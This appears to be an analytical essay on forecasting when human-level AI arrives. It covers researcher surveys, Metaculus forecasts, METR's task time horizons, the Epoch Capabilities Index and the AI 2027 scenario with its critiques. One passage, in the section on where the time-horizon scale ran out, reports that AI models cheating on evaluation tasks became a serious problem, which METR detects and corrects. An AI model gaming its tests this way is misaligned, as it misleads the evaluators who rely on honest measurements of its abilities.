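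Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds about right for the problem's difficulty, whatever the year. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas dates would not have moved at all if respondents had fixed years in mind and learned nothing new. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these predictions. On this account, the 2016 researchers owed some of their accuracy to luck, because AI happened to reach the moderately hard milestones after about the wait they had guessed. The nine early results in the second survey aren't independent, since a single system produced five of them.

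Researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach first. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, they expected the Angry Birds milestone to be among the first reached, but AI still had not reached it in 2023.

Researchers revised their dates most for mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051, but in 2022 they expected it in 2027. Their date for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. Still, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Experts disagree widely about this. In a 2025 survey cited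 by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. If the proof is right, the survey's date was 28 years too late. But mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd warns that this could take several years. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the approach that he and Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had used in AI-assisted work on related equations, which they had just released. OpenAI denied having access to their work. The dispute over credit matters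 little for the forecast, since both efforts used AI.

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results. It said that many came with proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and that the others could contain errors. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered mathematicians' first impressions. One of them, Roman Sauer, found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, which he called "deeply creative". Praise from a specialist two days after the release is good evidence that the work is serious, but it doesn't show that every step is correct. If the Navier–Stokes proof fails, AI will have beaten the 2054 date only if one of the other problems is famous enough to count.

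### The crowd on Metaculus

The surveys recorded forecasts at four points in time, but Metaculus forecasters can change their answers on any day, so their dates show more clearly what they were reacting to. The easier of the site's two AGI questions, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play a difficult video game. For the harder one, the system has to build a Lego model, solve coding problems like those set in job interviews, and do well on difficult exam questions from a wide range of subjects. Under either question, it must also be able to explain its choices and hold a conversation well enough to be taken for a person.

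According to Alexander, the crowd's forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, and then gradually moved about 15 years later. It fell sharply again around April 2022. The Decoder reported that the forecast moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year.

Most commenters on the site attributed the 2022 drop to PaLM, a Google language model. Google had trained it with much more computing power than GPT-3 but no major new idea, and it was correspondingly better. One forecaster said that although the scaling laws had predicted this, seeing it happen removed some uncertainty. Another thought the crowd's earlier forecasts had been badly out of line with the field. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded many other people, but they barely changed the forecast for the easier question.

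The date for the harder question kept falling for longer, and then turned.

| When forecast | Median date for the harder question |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2041 |
| February 2024 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 or October 2032 |

The first two rows come from Convergence Analysis, the third from a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the fourth from Longterm Wiki. The newest value is uncertain because two copies of Metaculus' question list, both labelled 26 July 2026, disagree. In the first, forecasters expect general AI in November 2030 and weakly general AI in September 2027, while in the second they expect them in October 2032 and August 2028. The second copy fits the March figure better. Both copies give later dates than forecasters expected around the start of 2025, which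 were April 2030 for general AI and, on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, December 2026 for weakly general AI.

### When a revision is reasonable

A large revision is not a mistake in itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the view that AI progress is fast and 80% to the view that it is slow. She then sees a result that had an 80% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so it is four times likelier under fast progress. By Bayes' rule, her belief in fast progress becomes

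(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 50%

Suppose she also thinks that human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. This one result then raises her overall probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 26% to 50%, which makes 2040 her median date. Her median might have been decades later before the result.

She also has to consider what she would have believed if the result had not appeared. She expected to see it with a probability of 0.32. Without it, her belief in fast progress would have dropped to 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6%. Averaging over both possibilities gives

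0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% ≈ 20%

which is where she started. The same is true for any evidence. If she could tell that next year's results would probably raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as human-level AI by 2040, should therefore not drift in a direction that anyone could have predicted. If it keeps moving the same way, she probably reacted too little to earlier evidence.

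The surveys look somewhat suspicious by this standard. The HLMI date moved earlier all three times, which would happen one time in eight if each move were equally likely to go either way. But the first move was only a year or two, and the date for every occupation moved later. Moves also don't have to be equally likely in both directions. The forecaster in the example loses confidence in fast progress about two times in three and gains a larger amount the other time. The milestones are better evidence of underreaction, because researchers expected to wait years for abilities that were three months away or already existed.

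After GPT-3, Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date more than 20 years earlier, then postponed it by 15 years. Alexander can find almost nothing to explain the reversal if the first move was justified. The forecasters seem to have overreacted to GPT-3 and later corrected themselves, then made another large move on evidence that mostly confirmed what they already had reason to believe.

Their shift to later dates after early 2025 has a simpler explanation. The rule against predictable drift applies to probabilities, and a median date does not follow it. Every month without AGI removes the earliest part of a forecast, so the median moves later even if nobody learns anything else. In February 2025 the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Spreading the probability evenly within each period puts about 16% of it before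 mid-March 2026. Once that time has passed without AGI, the new median is the date by which the original forecast reaches

16% + (100% − 16%) ÷ 2 = 58%

which is late 2032. The crowd's actual median in March 2026 was September 2032. Spreading the probability evenly is crude and probably exaggerates the effect, but the later date doesn't show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress. The same effect should have pushed the survey dates slightly later, so their fall reflects a somewhat larger change of mind than the dates alone suggest.

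Some of that fall could be due to a change in who answered. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and the date fell most that year. But the date fell again in December 2024, when the survey again covered six venues. The latest survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. If they expect human-level AI sooner than other researchers do, as the heads of their companies do, the 2042 date is too late to summarize the field's views.

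Another possible explanation is excitement about products. Kokotajlo, who was working at OpenAI at the time, said that people often revise their dates around a "splashy" event because it prompts them to reconsider and to talk to one another, even if the event teaches them little. This could explain why researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT and not after earlier technical papers. Their revisions may still have been justified, since they had badly misjudged what ChatGPT could do. Excitement about products explains the Metaculus forecasts less well, because the crowd's expected date dropped sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT.

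Forecasters may also copy one another. Metaculus users can see the crowd's date before they enter their own, while survey respondents answer separately but read much of the same news. Copying could shift the median date too far in either direction. It's hard to detect from published medians, because forecasters who independently notice the same evidence will also shift their dates in the same direction.

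## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do, 2025 to 2026

When researchers and Metaculus forecasters revised their dates for human-level AI, they were mostly reacting to particular models, such as PaLM or ChatGPT. They had no single measurement that covered the models from 2019 to the latest ones, because benchmarks saturated too quickly. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could forecast the benchmark scores of the AIs of 2027, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon to provide a single measurement, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

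### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. They needed these short tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything that took a person more than a minute. Most of the others were longer jobs in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took a person 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

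They timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. They estimated the length of the other 21 tasks.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* rises:

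*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those figures imply a *β* of about 1, which simplifies the formula to *h*/(*h* + *t*). The curve therefore gives the model a 94% chance of completing a four-minute task and an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

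An AI with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time overall on one-hour tasks, but it may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long it can work unattended, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

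The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means a constant doubling time, and the fitted doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. A revised version of the paper gives 207 days.

### Three dates for a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, a working month. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job's background as a new employee does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is a convenient starting point because METR's later tables put its horizon at exactly 60 minutes:

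log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings

At 207 days per doubling, this takes a little over four years. Starting from o3 instead brings the date forward by only a few months. Changing the doubling time has a much larger effect. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raises the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table extrapolates at each rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

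| Models behind the rate | Doubling time | One working month | Prediction for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | spring 2029 | about 3 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | October 2027 | about 6 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | December 2026 | about 15 hours |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR measured its horizon at just under 12 hours. The horizon had doubled 3.6 times in 346 days, or once every 97 days. The 89-day rate came closest to this, and the 207-day rate was far too slow.

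This comparison makes the faster rates look better than it should, however. METR fitted them in January 2026 to models released up to November 2025, so they already reflected most of the growth they seem to predict, and only the last ten weeks were new. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November, at about 4.9 hours. Extrapolating from there at the three rates gives about 6, 7 and 9 hours for February. All three are too low, but the measurement is too imprecise to choose between them. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

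In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes it, but the 131-day and 89-day rates do not. It would probably change those rates little, since a 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, and at the 89-day rate horizons double about eight times in two years.

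The first version of the paper offers a fairer test. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that the models of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, but warned that an extrapolation from so few models would not be robust. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 104-day rate gives 10 hours for February 2026, close to the measured 12, while the long-run rate they preferred gives about 3. The 104-day rate was more accurate, although the small sample gave readers at the time good reason to distrust it.

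### How far to trust the measurements

An AI that fails half the time is of little use in many jobs, so Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend at 80% success. They found a doubling time of 213 days, almost the same as at 50%. If the two doubling times are equal, requiring the higher success rate delays the forecast date for every task length by the same amount. In their extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, halving the model's time horizon delays the forecast date for tasks that take a working month by about 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

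The 80% horizon may now be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was a quarter. Between those two models, the 80% horizon therefore doubled about every 155 days, while the 50% horizon doubled about every 97. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the test. METR expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability, such as 99%, but measuring it would take many more tasks with almost no errors in them.

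The shape of the curve explains part of the gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

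The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest ratings are the most likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR's attempt to correct for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers the correction very uncertain.

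Leaving out METR's public tasks has an effect of similar size. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Using only private tasks and also correcting for noisy task lengths gives 5 hours 20 minutes. These changes make much less difference to older models, so if that figure is right, the horizon has doubled about every 143 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 131-day rate's prediction of 6 hours would then be closer than the 89-day rate's prediction of 15 hours. METR found that reasonable alternative analyses generally give horizons within its published intervals, but those intervals are wide enough to include both predictions.

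Critics have also complained that the test has too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, where the original test had only 14 tasks. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors concedes that the time horizon is not a data-efficient measure and says the team made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. The paper itself argues more convincingly that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the growth rate is more certain than any single value.

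That defence works only if a change of tasks affects all models about equally, and in Time Horizon 1.1 it did not. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. Kwa and colleagues had also found that the doubling time depends on the tasks. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, it was about 70 days, which they attribute partly to people underestimating how long the easiest problems take.

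Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the fast growth since then came in the range where difficulty hardly rises. This can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 12.

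### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, the instructions are complete, and nothing changes while the AI works. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by about 8%, after adjusting for task length. But success rates improved about as much on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. This may not hold for work as messy as writing a research paper, because none of the tasks they rated were that messy.

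Companies have since published data on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Treating each range as a single length and fitting METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about what METR measured for o3, a model released 18 months earlier.

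Much of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers. If outsiders are slower than those researchers by the same factor as METR's contractors were slower than insiders on METR's code, a task that takes the researchers two hours would take outsiders between ten hours and a working week. Measured by contractors' times, OpenAI's agents would then look about as capable as METR's results imply.

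Naam argues that growth is also slower on real work. He compares horizons at 80% success and finds that OpenAI's horizons grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict. At 50% success, the calculation above implies a doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent rates but faster than its long-run rate of seven months, so it supports only part of his argument. The calculation depends on four rounded percentages and one company's estimates.

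METR has begun to test work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in its November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, is easy to apply to tasks with checkable answers but harder to apply when nobody can quickly judge whether the work was good.

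For these reasons, a date for a one-month horizon isn't a date for AGI. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* argues that the 2025 paper says little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. One of that paper's main authors, in a January note for METR (2026), also thinks many people draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. An AGI that could do everything human experts can do would also have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend either speeds up before AGI arrives or stops being useful. To get a date for AGI from the trend, a forecaster has to choose a finite horizon and argue that an AI with that horizon would be AGI, or close to it.

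### Where the scale ran out

The time horizon solved the saturation problem for about a year. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A test can measure a model's ability accurately only if it includes enough tasks that the model usually fails, and METR had too few.

Cheating became a serious problem at about the same time. METR uses software to search for suspicious attempts, has several people review them, and corrects the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the cheating attempts as failures instead of discarding them changes the estimated task length by 2.7 doublings, or eight months of progress at the 89-day rate and eleven at the 131-day rate.

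Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that they include far longer tasks than the earlier ones and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal, also writing second-hand, says recent models finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours for a model released between September and November, the horizon has doubled every 105 to 120 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the 89-day rate, it would have reached at least 75 hours by then. On this evidence, December 2026 looks too early for a horizon of a working month, though 40 hours is already far ahead of the long-run trend.

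### A second yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. The index can then compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI can also add harder benchmarks when old ones are saturated. But the index's units are arbitrary, so a point doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work.

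In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of 8. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

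The faster rate has continued. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, and the earlier rate would have led to a score of about 158. Epoch's estimate of the faster rate used data up to December 2025, so about two-thirds of this period came after the data it was based on. Unreleased models may be improving even faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on its own index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

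The ECI and METR's time horizon both show faster progress from 2024, but they aren't independent evidence, because they cover many of the same models and rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Model rankings within the ECI also vary by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and in mathematics, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 outscores it on software engineering, 167 to 164. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

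### Which years to fit

The three dates for a working month differ because each comes from a trend fitted to a different span of past data, called the fitting window. If the true growth rate is constant, a longer window is better because more data averages out the noise. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a two-year forecast a typical error of 1.6*K* with six years of data and 2.0*K* with two, where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. Even if *K* were a whole doubling, dropping the oldest four years would add only 0.4 doublings to the error.

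If the growth rate has changed, including the older years can cause a much larger error. Over two years, the 207-day rate gives 3.5 doublings and the 131-day rate gives 5.6, so a forecaster who chose the wrong one would be off by about two doublings. Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress had a similar problem, since she relied on a rate measured on older and easier tasks.

Recent data can also be misleading. A few models in a row may do well by chance, and Metaculus forecasters seem to have overreacted to GPT-3. Using a short window of recent data is easier to defend when there is an independent reason to think the growth rate has changed. There was one in early 2025, because developers had begun using much more reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues discussed this but couldn't tell whether it would keep growth fast or give a single, short-lived boost.

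*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. While that share is small, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets, but not indefinitely. If growth does slow, extrapolating from the 89-day doubling time will overestimate horizons, just as the 207-day doubling time underestimated them in 2025.

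A forecaster who can't tell whether a change will last can give some weight to each rate. In March 2025, the 104-day rate put a working month in April 2027 and the 212-day rate put it in mid-2029. A forecast that gave weight to both would have covered at least the period between those dates and some time on either side. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031, which begins more than a year after April 2027. The interval allowed for errors in measuring the long-run trend but, as they acknowledged, not for a change in the trend itself.

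## AI 2027 and the models behind it, 2025 to August 2026

A trend line with a single doubling time leaves out anything that would change the rate. By 2025 forecasters had reasons to expect both slower and faster progress, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists the main ones. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and staff this quickly for long, which would slow progress, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. To include both effects, forecasters can build a simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different guesses for each input, or write a scenario, a dated account of how events might unfold. The writer of a scenario must choose consistent figures for revenue, chips and abilities, which readers can later compare with what happened.

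### A scenario for 2027

The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as the sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In that post, Alexander, who also wrote the text of AI 2027, praises the earlier scenario as a garbled but reasonable history of the four years that followed.

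In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027. Its AI then speeds up research so much that by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

The authors thought 2027 was among the most likely single years for this, but none of them had it as a median. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in the middle of 2029. In *Timelines Forecast*, the scenario's technical supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave overall medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively.

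They used two methods to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

### Extending the time horizon

The simpler method extends METR's trend until AI reaches the task length that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.

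Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought an AI would have to do much better on METR's tidy tasks than on real ones. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They also disagreed with METR about the shape of the trend. Each gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. In their version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

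4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time for all doublings never exceeds 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. The table shows both kinds of growth from March 2025, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
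| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | never | December 2028 |

The disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years if each doubling takes the same time, but by about eight months if each takes less time than the last. The full simulation also added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does, and sped up progress as AI began to help with research. That speedup is the main reason Lifland's median for this method was 2027, earlier than the dates for his requirement in the table.

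One argument for superexponential growth in time horizons is that long tasks may require few skills that medium ones don't. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may involve learning something new. Another is that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, which the trend could reach only by speeding up. Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure about both arguments. Current AI relies more on knowledge than people do, so the comparison with people may not hold. And METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it outperforms people, so even a superhuman system could have a finite horizon.

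### Adding up the gaps

The other method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks that people had worked on for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score about as well as the best human. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. They also asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates.

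| Gap | Lifland, months | FutureSearch, months |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

The simulation then shortened these totals to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland's median for this method was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains that an AI could saturate RE-Bench by writing about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting, which may be very far from doing a company's real work.

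A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* doubts the whole approach because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and keep discovering new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is, with the concession that people once thought chess required general intelligence. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for "anything else", which includes undiscovered gaps, but he had no data to base this estimate on.

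### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts, so the measured horizon hardly affects the answer. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the forecast would have included about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years if every doubling took the same time, but eight months if each took 10% less time than the last. The original simulation treated that 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

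titotal also showed how little the data could settle. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's measurements about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Six stories that could each claim to fit the data, with some excuse for ignoring inconvenient points, gave dates for a superhuman coder from 2026 to 2035, or never. The curves that the simulation actually produced from the authors' central estimates fitted the history worse than either of the three-number curves.

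Some of titotal's other complaints were about presentation. The supplement fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by hand. The forecasters had also widely shared a graph as the model's prediction, although it did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, and accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They also agreed they should have explained that even their "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research. They called their choice of superexponential curve "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible.

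The main disagreement was whether to model effects for which there is little data. titotal thought that a complicated model needs strong evidence or theory behind it and that this one had neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that leaving out an important effect is also an assumption, and a worse one, and that their model was still the least bad one available. Their argument applies to METR's simpler extrapolation, which assumes that AI will not speed up AI research at all, something few people on either side believe. But a simulation built mostly on guesses is evidence of what its builders think, and its many charts can make it look better supported than it is. When another reader made this criticism, Lifland agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason for distrust. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

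Lifland and Kokotajlo at first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but later added that it might. Lifland had already revised the model in May in response to earlier feedback, moving his medians for the two methods to 2029 and 2030.

A more damaging error came to light later. The code was supposed to estimate how much AI would be speeding up research at each point on the way to a superhuman coder. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast at the end, the extra speed is 0.1 now and 7.5 at the end. Halfway there, on a scale of constant multiplication, the total should be

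1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.87

The code applied the same rule to the totals without subtracting 1 first, and got

1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 3.06

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this error made the median about nine months too early. titotal had noticed that the code, when run backwards to 2022, gave a speedup of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. This was a symptom of the error, because the intended formula can never go below 1.

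### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model on December 31, 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. This is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The simulations of this stage range from superintelligence within months to progress that stalls until companies build more computing power.

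With Lifland's central estimates, the new model dates a superhuman coder to December 2031. The old one gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 without it. AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference, about five years:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
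| Research also needs computing power for experiments | about 1 year |
| Updated estimates of other inputs, mainly time horizons | about 1 year |

New measurements explain only part of the delay in the last row. The original model's builders had unknowingly assumed that each software improvement is as easy to find as the one before. Most of the delay therefore came from better reasoning about facts already available in April 2025, which supports titotal's view that the original model was not ready to be relied on heavily.

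The group still extrapolated time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the result still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With constant doublings, Kokotajlo's date moved five years later, to 2034. He was also unsure whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

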